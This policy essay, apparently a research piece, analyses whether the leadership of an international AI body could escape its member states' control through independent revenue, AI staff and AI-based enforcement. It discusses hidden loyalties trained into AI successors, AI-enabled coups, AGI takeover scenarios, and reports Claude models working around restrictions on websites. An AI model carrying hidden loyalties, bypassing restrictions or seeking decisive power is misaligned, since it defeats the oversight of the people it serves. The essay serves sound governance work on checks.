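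Growth of this kind cannot go on for long. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers had absorbed most of the world's AI compute, continued fourfold growth would require that spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the economy. A month later Epoch found that capital spending at five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations. If lenders lost confidence while the body was still growing, it would have to go back to its members for money, and they would regain some of their lost power.

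At maturity, the body would stop expanding and mostly replace old equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, with construction costs spread over its lifetime. That rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A body that held steady at 5 gigawatts would need between $35 billion and $65 billion a year for compute. Revenue equal to Anthropic's annualized $68 billion would cover that, but at the upper end it would leave little for staff and other expenses.

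There are early signs that a surplus is possible. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, while it spent only $482 million on capital equipment. But the company has since disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It had not yet shown that it could earn a surplus while paying for capacity on that scale.

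### How long the income would last

An income that disappears in a year would not free the leadership for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest when a level of performance was new, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

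Suppose the AI body earns $100 million a month from one model, stops training new ones, and has to match the falling market price for that level of performance. If it sells the same amount of work every month, its monthly income falls to $53 million after one quarter, $28 million after two and about $8 million after a year. By then, it would have to sell nearly 13 times as much work to keep earning $100 million a month.

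Anthropic's accounts show a much milder effect. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5 percent of second-quarter revenue, while total revenue grew by 47 percent. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye hold performance constant, while Anthropic's customers move on to better models. More than 80 percent of its revenue came from models six months old or less (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). A developer at the frontier can charge high prices for each new model, but one that stops releasing them would probably lose most of its income within a year or two.

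Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for finished work. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may reflect subsidies. If so, costs have fallen more slowly than prices. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) adds that frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance, which makes competition from open-weight models less of a threat to frontier developers than it looks.

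The rapid decline in prices helps the members because, if they can block the next training run, they can also cut off most of the leadership's future income, even if they contribute nothing themselves. But the pressure might not work quickly, since the leadership could live on its savings while income fell.

The draft treaty would slow the decline, because its limit on members' own training runs might leave the body as the only seller of frontier AI in nine rich countries. The body could then keep its prices high for years. But the monopoly would last only as long as governments enforced the limit on their own companies, so the body would be most profitable under the arrangement that made its profits depend most on states.

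### Why income from customers still depends on states

With revenue from customers, an international body's leadership could easily withstand the loss of any one payer, but it would still depend on governments. Anthropic, for example, has more than 11,900 customers that each pay at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 that pay more than $10 million. Although control over this income is widely spread, in the terms of resource dependence theory, all these customers are subject to governments, and a government can stop thousands of them from buying at once.

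The most direct method is for a member to forbid its companies to buy from the AI body, or to require a licence that it can withdraw. If the models ran in its territory, the member could also use export controls to block foreign sales. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on exports of advanced models was a control of this kind.

Suppose a body has yearly costs of $90 billion and earns $100 billion, of which $40 billion comes from customers in one large member state. If that state closes its market, the body's income drops to $60 billion, and its ratio of income to costs falls from 1.11 to 0.67. Three members whose markets bring in $10 billion each would have to close them together to cut income by even $30 billion. Market access therefore gives the largest economy leverage of its own, which it could use to stop a rogue director or to dictate to a loyal one.

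Taxes work more gradually. Treaties normally exempt international organizations from direct tax in the states that host them. Members could limit this exemption to income that the board has approved, so that income from unauthorized sales would be taxable. They could also tax customers' purchases, but a modest tax would mostly raise the price, which customers might accept if no other AI were as good.

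Sanctions would reach the body through its banks. Customers have to pay through a bank, and the government that supervises the bank can freeze the body's account faster than it can change trade law. This depends on the body keeping its money where members' courts and regulators can reach it, which a charter could require. An account in a non-member state would be much harder for members to freeze.

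Governments would also be customers. They could reduce the AI body's income by having a hospital system or defence ministry stop buying, without forbidding anyone else to buy. But public agencies that rely on the body's models would suffer from their own boycott, and the body's leadership would know it. Long public contracts could weaken governments' leverage further by obliging them to keep paying during a dispute, unless the contracts let members suspend payment after a vote of the board.

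All of these measures would let members withhold money from the body. But most would take effect too slowly if its leadership had large savings, and some would hurt the members as much as the body.

### Funding and autonomy in UN agencies

Some international bodies already earn their own money. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, gets most of its income from fees that companies and inventors pay to seek patents and register trademarks in many countries at once. Its member states still vote on its budget, and its income depends on their cooperation, since nobody would pay for an international filing that national offices ignored. An AI body could probably become more independent than WIPO, because an AI model is useful to a customer whether or not any government recognizes it.

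Studies of funding provide only indirect evidence. The Joint Inspection Unit warned that voluntary donors can shift an agency's priorities. If so, a large income from customers should make the staff less dependent on governments, though customers would have priorities of their own.

Heldt and Schmidtke's comparison comes closer to a test, but it covers only six organizations and measures their resources and formal freedoms. It does not measure whether officials with their own income defied their members more often, which a drafter would also want to know. The most useful case for a drafter is the International Monetary Fund, whose lending rules kept it from spending all of its large income. An AI body could likewise earn a great deal and remain under its members' control, as long as they decided how it spent the money.

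### Budget rules for a charter

The members could require that all income go into an account from which the leadership may spend only what the board has voted for that year. Under this rule of annual appropriation, even a rich body would need the board's approval each year to spend its money. The charter has to specify what happens if the board cannot agree. If last year's budget continues automatically, the leadership stays fully funded without the board's agreement. If spending drops to the minimum needed to keep the sites safe, the leadership has reason to seek agreement, but a minority can block the budget to extract concessions.

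If the budget were an ordinary decision under the draft treaty, the United States could pass or reject it alone with its 52 percent of the vote. If the budget needed a two-thirds majority, the United States could still block it, but so could the other members together.

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. An AI body that could promise only one year's payments would face the same higher prices, so its leaders would have good commercial reasons to ask for exceptions to the annual limit. Each exception would reduce what the board could refuse later. Tully counted $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts, 70 percent of which could not be cancelled. If the body already owed 90 percent of next year's budget under contracts, the board could decide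 only the remaining 10 percent, so a rising share of committed spending would be a sign that annual appropriation is failing.

A cap on reserves would shorten how long a disobedient leadership could survive without income. In the earlier example, a six-week limit was enough to make a cutoff work. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity, equal to about 25 months of operating expenses, and its November share sales raised more than $117 billion before costs. Reserves that large protect a company from a bad year, but they would let the head of an AI body ignore its members for several budget cycles.

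The cap should cover unused credit as well as cash, since Anthropic's figure includes a credit line. It should also cover prepaid compute, because a leadership that has already paid for a year of data-centre time needs little cash. Growing deposits with suppliers, or a new foundation or subsidiary that holds money outside the cap, would be a sign that the cap is failing. A strict cap makes the body more fragile, so the members could hold an emergency fund for it in an account that the leadership cannot access.

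Once the reserves are full, any surplus could go back to the members in proportion to their contributions. This would keep the leadership from saving for a confrontation, but it would also give governments a reason to avoid one, because cutting the body off would end these payments. If the body returned $20 billion a year and finance ministries came to rely on it, the members' threat to shut it down would be much less credible. Members could reduce this problem by paying the surplus into a fund for one-off projects. The rule could still fail if the leadership spent the surplus on expansion every year, or if governments started to list it as regular income in their budgets.

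The last rule would forbid borrowing without the members' consent. A ban that covered only loans to the AI body would miss most of the ways AI companies now raise money. In the $34.5 billion chip deal, as Epoch AI describes it, a separate company set up for the transaction borrowed the money, bought the machines and leased them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's promise to pay rent attracted the lenders. The charter would therefore have to treat long leases, guarantees and minimum-purchase contracts as borrowing, whoever signs the loan. Otherwise the leadership could borrow without consent by having outside companies take on debt that only the AI body's future payments could repay.

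## Could the body work without staff from member states?

Even a leadership that could pay all its bills would need someone to do the work. In the earlier example of the dismissed director, four governments could have stopped the training run by recalling the engineers they had lent. The engineers could also have stopped it on their own initiative.

### Skill and refusal

An international body with human staff depends on states partly because few people can train a frontier model. Governments can recall engineers they have lent, and can make it harder for other citizens to join, for instance by withdrawing their security clearances. This dependence would end once AI could do the engineers' work.

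The body is also tied to its member states because its staff can refuse to cooperate. An official can decline an order, resign, tell a government or a newspaper what is happening, or stay more loyal to a home country than to the director. Members do not have to organize any of this, and they may not know that something is wrong until an official tells them.

How much this protects members depends on how many people a secret project needs. Suppose a director starts a training run without the board's knowledge, and each person who knows about it decides independently whether to report it. The table gives the chance that at least one of them reports it.

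| People who know | If each has a 2% chance of reporting | If each has a 4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 98% |
| 30 | 45% | 71% |
| 10 | 18% | 34% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |

Colleagues influence each other, so one person reporting the project to member states may prompt others to do the same, or everyone may stay silent out of fear. But if automation shrinks the team from a hundred people to three, member states lose most of their chance of hearing about the project, even if those three are no more loyal to the director than the others were.

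### The argument that AI staff would be loyal to leaders alone

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of this danger. Forethought published it nine months before the draft treaty. It is about small groups seizing control of a state, but much of the reasoning also applies to other institutions.

It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might stop cooperating. AI that outperformed these people could replace them. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, whereas developers could train AI to obey one person. Leaders would have reasons to want this even if they had no plans to seize power, and they already have the authority to press for it. They would face less scrutiny in a war or other emergency. Once AI had replaced the staff, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal or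 unethical order.

In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. If an executive told the system to build a hidden loyalty into its successor, it would comply, since no law forbids that. A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution while it works for someone else. Because each generation helps build the next, it could pass the loyalty on.

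The argument assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields and can do physical as well as mental work, that institutions hand their work over to it, and that developers can choose whom it obeys. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that all this required AI far more advanced than any that existed. They also thought it would then be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing.

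The director of an AI body would need far fewer loyal workers than a coup leader, and perhaps less capable AI, because the director would only be trying to keep a data centre running for a few months after being dismissed. An international secretariat is also further from the courts, legislatures and newspapers that watch a national government. Treaties often give international organizations immunity from national courts, so an AI system trained to "follow the law" would need a way to determine which law applied. If the board dismissed a director who then called the vote invalid, both would claim to speak for the organization, and a system trained to obey "the organization" would receive contradictory orders.

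Under the draft treaty, however, a contractor would train the AI. A director with no engineers of their own could hardly build an AI workforce that was personally loyal to them, but the contractor's executives might, and so might a government that put pressure on those executives. All three candidates Forethought names for contractor are American companies or belong to one. A hidden loyalty in the AI could therefore let a member state capture the body just as easily as it could let the leadership rebel.

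### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The best evidence concerns AI research, which would also be an AI body's most important work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

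If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so losing the AI would slow it by 40 percent. But members would want to know what would happen if the people left, and they cannot work that out from a speed-up. Suppose AI does its share of the steps instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. AI would then be doing half the steps if the pace had doubled, and nine tenths if it had risen tenfold. In both cases, the work would stop if the people left. To learn whether staff still matter, members should ask for tests in which AI works without staff.

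Figures on code also measure the output of people working with AI, so they don't show how much AI could do without them. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher got done, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree.

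*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closer to testing AI on its own. In the study, AI agents did alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They worked on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on the methods that scored best. A separate program scored the methods, and another AI system checked the code for cheating.

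The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the failures. The AI's best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the AI closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

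The comparison favored the AI, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The agents were also cheap. At the study's rate of about $4 an hour for each agent, five agents cost $960 for a full 48-hour run, not counting the chips that train the models, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours. When someone has already defined success and built a test for it, a body that controlled frontier AI would soon have little need for engineers on loan from member states to find the method.

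*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a less routine skill, designing a series of experiments on a given problem and drawing conclusions from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the human experts' scores with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95 percent interval for its computing efficiency is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts'. But models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so member states probably won't keep much leverage by supplying staff with this skill.

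Models did worse at judging which research was worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had firm views. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. The sample is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the paper suggests that later models could close the gap.

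People are not very reliable at judging proposals either. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. After they talked in pairs, agreement was 68 percent, but that figure includes only the judgements they felt strongly about. If a charter reserves this work for people, it should probably give it to a panel that has to discuss each case, because one official with a veto might do little better than chance.

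In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found a gap. They had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on specific approaches. This is weaker evidence than *TASTE*, because a proposal can be good without resembling what researchers did next.

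Poor judgement matters most when the AI's own safety is in question. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), gradually handing alignment research over to AI could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. People may miss the AI's errors on tasks that are hard to check. An international AI body would still need people to decide what to measure, which projects to support and whether a model is safe enough to release.

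These jobs may need only a few dozen people, which would weaken the members' position even while the body still needed staff. A director could choose them personally and pay them very well, and the table above shows how much less likely a small group is to report anything. These studies also don't cover the lawyers, diplomats and maintenance technicians the body would employ.

### Whom AI staff would obey

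AI staff would follow whoever set their training and, within the limits of that training, whoever wrote their instructions. The director's title alone would give no authority over them. If the director could write instructions but not retrain the model, it might still refuse some orders. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small amount of new data, can remove such refusals, and AI developers' technical staff often fine-tune models. So whoever has permission to fine-tune the body's models has more control than the director over which orders the models follow.

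Replacing staff with AI could leave member states better informed than before, if they controlled how the AI was trained. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. The body's AI systems could likewise alert the board if the director tried to hide a project or get round a vote. Unlike human staff, these systems would have no careers to protect, and they would be present wherever the work was done.

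Today's AI systems are not perfectly obedient either. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's latest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

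Such unreliability would worry a director who wanted to keep a secret, but it would do little to protect the member states. Officials usually refuse an order because they think it is wrong, whereas a model that misreads its instructions is as likely to mishandle the board's order to stop as the director's order to continue. Developers are also trying to remove these faults, so a charter should not rely on them.

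### Staffing rules for a charter

Members should approve the model specification, the document that describes how an AI system should behave and that its developers use to train it. It should state whose orders count after the board dismisses a director, and who certifies that the vote took place. It should also tell the AI to refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant a hidden loyalty. And it must limit the instructions that the leadership writes for the AI each day, because a director could otherwise use them to get the same result as changing the specification.

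The draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote to change the AI's design, so the United States could normally block a change but not impose one. But if companies bought the entire 23 percent open to later investors, and the treaty excluded their non-voting shares from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points. That is 67.5 percent of the vote, just enough to impose a change alone. Forethought's note prevents this by also requiring the founding members' separate approval, but the treaty text does not include that requirement.

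Board approval has drawbacks. Governments may take months to agree on a rule that engineers need this week, and cautious rules make the AI less useful, which gives the leadership a good argument for dropping them. Members could detect unauthorized changes with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model weights that changes if anyone alters them. Each government could keep a copy of the fingerprint and check it against the model in use. Because every fine-tuned version has its own fingerprint, the body would need a register of approved versions. If the body did more and more of its work with "internal" or "experimental" models outside the register, the members would be losing control of the specification, even if its text never changed.

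Audits for hidden loyalties would check whether the finished model matches the approved document. Auditors need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally also to the training code and the record of who changed it. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single dominant project is difficult to audit because outsiders have no comparable AI, and the project's own AI might be compromised. The draft treaty would create this problem by limiting members' training runs. Members could reduce it by keeping an older, already audited model in separate custody and using it to examine new ones, although the older model would fall further behind with each generation.

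Audits cause delay, and one as long as METR's assessment would take up nearly half of the six months in which Anthropic's models earn most of their revenue. Audits also risk leaks, since auditors who see everything could pass it on to a rival. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public report, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included an analysis of what might slow further progress. An AI body would have similar reasons for secrecy, so its charter should let some of the members' representatives read the full report. They could then see whether auditors were losing access, for instance if each report relied on less of the training record than the last.

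The auditors also need some independence from the body they examine. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), donations fund METR and it takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Member states could pay an AI body's auditors directly and choose them without the leadership's consent.

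The charter could also reserve a minimum number of posts for people. Davidson and colleagues recommend that different human teams control different stages of AI development even after AI could do all of it. For an AI body, the reserved functions might include choosing safety tests, approving training data, reviewing changes to the training code and signing off releases. The charter would need to name these functions, because the leadership could fill a simple quota with drivers and receptionists. The salaries would be affordable, since two hundred people at $150 an hour would cost about $60 million a year, less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's annualized expenses.

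Lost time would be a much larger problem. If AI can prepare ten releases while a panel considers one, the leadership will ask for lighter review, and rivals outside the body may be moving faster. The body could easily keep the reviewers but leave them too little time to review properly. If they had 24 minutes for each change to the code and the volume of code grew eightfold, as it did at Anthropic, they would have three minutes for each change. Members should therefore track how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they refuse approval. If the time kept falling and the approval rate approached 100 percent, the reviewers would no longer be much of a check.

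The leadership might also argue that AI had become good enough to remove the minimum. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. People can honestly disagree about whether such a threshold has been crossed, so the member states should decide when the rule changes.

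Some of the reserved posts could go to people on loan from governments, with a right to report home. International civil servants usually may not take instructions from any government, and the UN Charter, for example, forbids UN staff to do so. Lent staff could still follow this rule if they were allowed to tell their governments what they see but not to take orders from them. Members would learn of trouble sooner, but they would also have to accept each other's informants inside the body, which would make it harder to keep model weights and research secret. If one government supplied most of the lent engineers, it could stop the work alone by recalling them, so the body's charter should cap each country's share of every critical team.

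This right would weaken if the leadership moved lent staff to posts where they saw little, or classified so much information that the staff had nothing to report. It would also weaken if many lent staff hoped for permanent jobs with the body, since a director could reward those who kept quiet.

Finally, the charter should protect people who refuse an order or report one. In the earlier example with 30 people, doubling each person's willingness to report raised the chance of a warning from 45 to 71 percent without adding any posts. Staff need a secure way to reach the board without going through the director. Because the body would probably be immune from national courts, they also need a tribunal whose judges the director cannot appoint or remove. These protections should also cover contractors' employees, who would do most of the work under the draft treaty.

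Some staff would misuse a right to refuse work and report concerns. They might refuse lawful work over an ordinary policy disagreement, or report a rumour that delayed an important release. Quick hearings would limit the damage, as would letting managers reassign the task while the case is open, unless the complaint is that the board has forbidden the task. If nobody complained, that could mean either that nothing was wrong or that nobody dared to speak. Members could learn more by checking whether staff who had complained had their contracts renewed less often than their colleagues did. If so, other staff would notice too, and fewer of them would speak up.

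## Could the body enforce its decisions without national forces?

An international body's staff can stop its director by refusing orders, and the body depends on national officials to make anyone outside it comply. If AI could do those officials' work, the leadership could punish a country for breaking the rules without asking another country for help. It could also use the same methods against the body's own member states.

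To enforce a rule, an enforcer has to detect the breach, penalize the violator, and survive the violator's retaliation. International bodies rely on states for something different in each of these tasks.

### Detecting a breach

Inspectors need a government's permission to enter its territory, and they can lose that access when member states use force. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept the IAEA out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, its inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it cannot check.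 Iran says talks on monitoring have to wait while it faces military threats, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

AI could do much of the analysis. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. An international body that controlled frontier AI could analyze all this material, but only if a government shared it.

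Such analysis might reveal an undeclared data centre, but it would rarely show what the chips inside were computing. This is why the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which aims to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), relies on inspectors. Developers would have to report large training runs, including their code and data, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Both countries would also keep using their own intelligence services to check compliance. Better AI could replace the analysts, but states would still supply the access and most of the data.

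### Imposing a cost

The IAEA has few penalties of its own. As Fisher (2023) summarizes its statute, the board calls on a state to correct a violation and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the violation continues, the board can suspend or end the agency's assistance, which hurts only a state that wants it.

The Security Council can order sanctions, but member states have to apply them. The UN Charter provided for agreements under which states would place troops at the Council's disposal. No state ever concluded one, according to Harvard Law School's *Arts 43–47 Primer* (2024), and since the Cold War the Council has relied on ad hoc coalitions.

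Forethought's draft treaty would punish countries by cutting them out of AI-related trade, so national customs and export officials would do most of the enforcing. Enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes, and the treaty does not stop an accused member from voting. The United States could therefore block any penalty against itself, which no other founding member could do alone.

AI might provide other penalties that need fewer national officials, such as disabling a violator's chips remotely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt another's AI development by withholding its key. Finke's analysis assumes that states will not have this ability. If the AI body's leadership held the keys instead, it could shut down a member's data centres without help from any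 government. But this would work only on chips with a built-in lock, and the governments that control chipmaking would have to require one.

Cyber operations would be easier for the body's leaders to prepare without permission. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, points out that cyberweapons need only a computer, not the enriched uranium or plutonium that nuclear weapons require. An AI body would have plenty of computers. But it could not rehearse an attack on the real target, so it could not be confident of success.

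Autonomous weapons would remove the risk that soldiers refuse an order. But the body would need factories to make them and bases to keep them in. These would all be on some state's territory and hard to hide from its government.

### Surviving retaliation

The International Criminal Court shows how a powerful state can retaliate without using force. On 9 October 2026 the United States, which is not a member, declared full sanctions on the court and gave it and its supporters six months to respond (Anderson 2026, *US sanctions against the ICC*). The sanctions will punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court, and could cripple it, according to van den Berg (2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). At the end of November the court's 125 member states were still deciding who might lead talks with Washington.

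Sanctions can also frighten off companies they do not cover. An expert quoted by DW, the German broadcaster, warned that firms outside the United States might stop serving the court to protect their American business. After earlier US sanctions in 2025, the court replaced Microsoft Office with an open-source German alternative.

An AI body could go further and write most of its own software, and it could probably defend its networks better than a court can. But it would still need others to provide banking services and chips. It would have more to lose than the court if those suppliers withdrew, unless its customers needed its AI so badly that their governments chose not to cut it off.

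| Part of enforcement | What states provide now | What AI might provide | What the body would still need from states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Access, satellites, intelligence | Analysis of evidence | Access and most of the data |
| Imposing a cost | Trade sanctions, troops | Remote disabling of chips, cyber operations, autonomous weapons | Rules that require locks in chips; land for factories and bases |
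| Surviving retaliation | Banking, supplies, physical protection | Software, network defence, armed robots | Banking, chips, land |

With the AI of late 2026, an international body could do more of its own detection than the IAEA can, and perhaps carry out some cyber operations, but it could not replace national forces. A larger dispute concerns whether a much more capable AI could replace them.

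### The argument that the first AGI project would become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note published on the same day as the draft treaty, argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. The argument has three premises:

- **Control of the AI's aims.** Developers can make AGI follow a chosen set of principles, and the project's governing board has the final say over them.
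- **A fast and concentrated rise in capability.** AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, and does so without much help from outside the project.
- **No effective check in time.** Other governments do not stop the project before it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.

A project in this position might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls these examples speculative but plausible, and does not claim to know how likely the scenario is.

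An intergovernmental project would be harder to stop than a company or a national project. A company's own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could threaten a national project with war or withhold components it needs to make chips. But a coalition could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer adversaries. With the draft treaty's four chipmaking founders as members, some of the strongest outside checks would become internal ones. Those checks would work only if the founders' governments could still use them against the body.

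MIRI disputes that developers could control the AI's aims. It expects that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe, after which neither the board nor the leadership would govern anything. Forethought also lists a takeover by misaligned AI as a possible outcome, so its argument applies only if control works.

### How fast capability could rise

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60 percent that, once AI automates AI research, better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. For comparison, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, which would mean two years of progress in one.

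Finke puts the leading American models about seven months ahead of China's. If American progress had been three times as fast as before for at least seven months, and China repeated each step seven months later, the gap would equal 21 months of progress at the old pace. If it had been ten times as fast, the gap would equal almost six years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks for this reason that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

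How concentrated the rise would be depends on its source. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) distinguish improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. A project could improve its software in secret with chips it already had. To get more or better chips, it would need manufacturers, whose governments could refuse.

Turning a large lead in software into military power would take time. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre to be built took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. Weapons and the factories that make them would probably take longer. Winter-Levy adds that states take much longer to test and adopt a new military technology than to invent it, although an AI body with few bureaucrats might be quicker.

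For some time, the leadership might be able to outthink every government while still depending on one of them to guard its buildings. The members would have to act during that time. Winter-Levy notes that rivals could see large new physical systems but might not notice a sudden improvement in how a state uses AI to analyse intelligence. Members that watched only for factories and weapons might therefore learn of the danger late.

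### Would nuclear weapons and rival AI prevent domination?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that an AI lead would bring world domination. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for how large a prize would have to be before a first strike made sense:

V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

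Here V\* is the smallest prize worth striking for, I is the up-front cost, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation. If the strike has a 95 percent chance of success, retaliation would kill 95 million people, and the up-front cost is negligible, the prize would have to be worth at least 5 million lives. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation would not restrain the leader in a race to AGI, because the leader would dominate its rivals so completely that they could not retaliate. But the paper's model assumes this domination, so it cannot show whether AI would overcome nuclear deterrence.

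Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani doubt that an advantage in AI would overcome a nuclear deterrent. An attacker would have to destroy all of the enemy's weapons, cut the links between its leaders and its forces, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched. Nobody can test such a plan in advance, and a single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. They also point out that overwhelming technical superiority did not let the United States impose its will on Vietnam or the Taliban.

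Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, write that nuclear arsenals use fairly simple technology and that nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they are not networked. If deterrence holds, they argue, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. But it could still win smaller wars, in which a nuclear threat would not be credible. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, from the Stimson Center, a think tank, finds serious flaws in the claim that a superior arsenal lets a state force its rivals to back down.

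On the other side, Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold for the country in the lead. That country might then be able to afford forces that threaten a rival's whole arsenal. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. He then supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. Making defence cheaper than attack would take more than the tenfold drop he forecasts, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's.

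Pimpale's concern about timing is stronger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) reports that construction of the first submarine in a new American class began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A country that saw its deterrent weakening could hardly replace it within a year or two. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that AI could make hidden weapons easier to find and speed up military decisions, which could cause a war even if nobody achieved domination.

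Rivals could also act before the leader got too far ahead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at AI supremacy. Pimpale thinks such sabotage would work only before the leader had trained sufficiently capable AI. Rival AI would be another check, but the draft treaty would remove much of it by restricting frontier training in member states.

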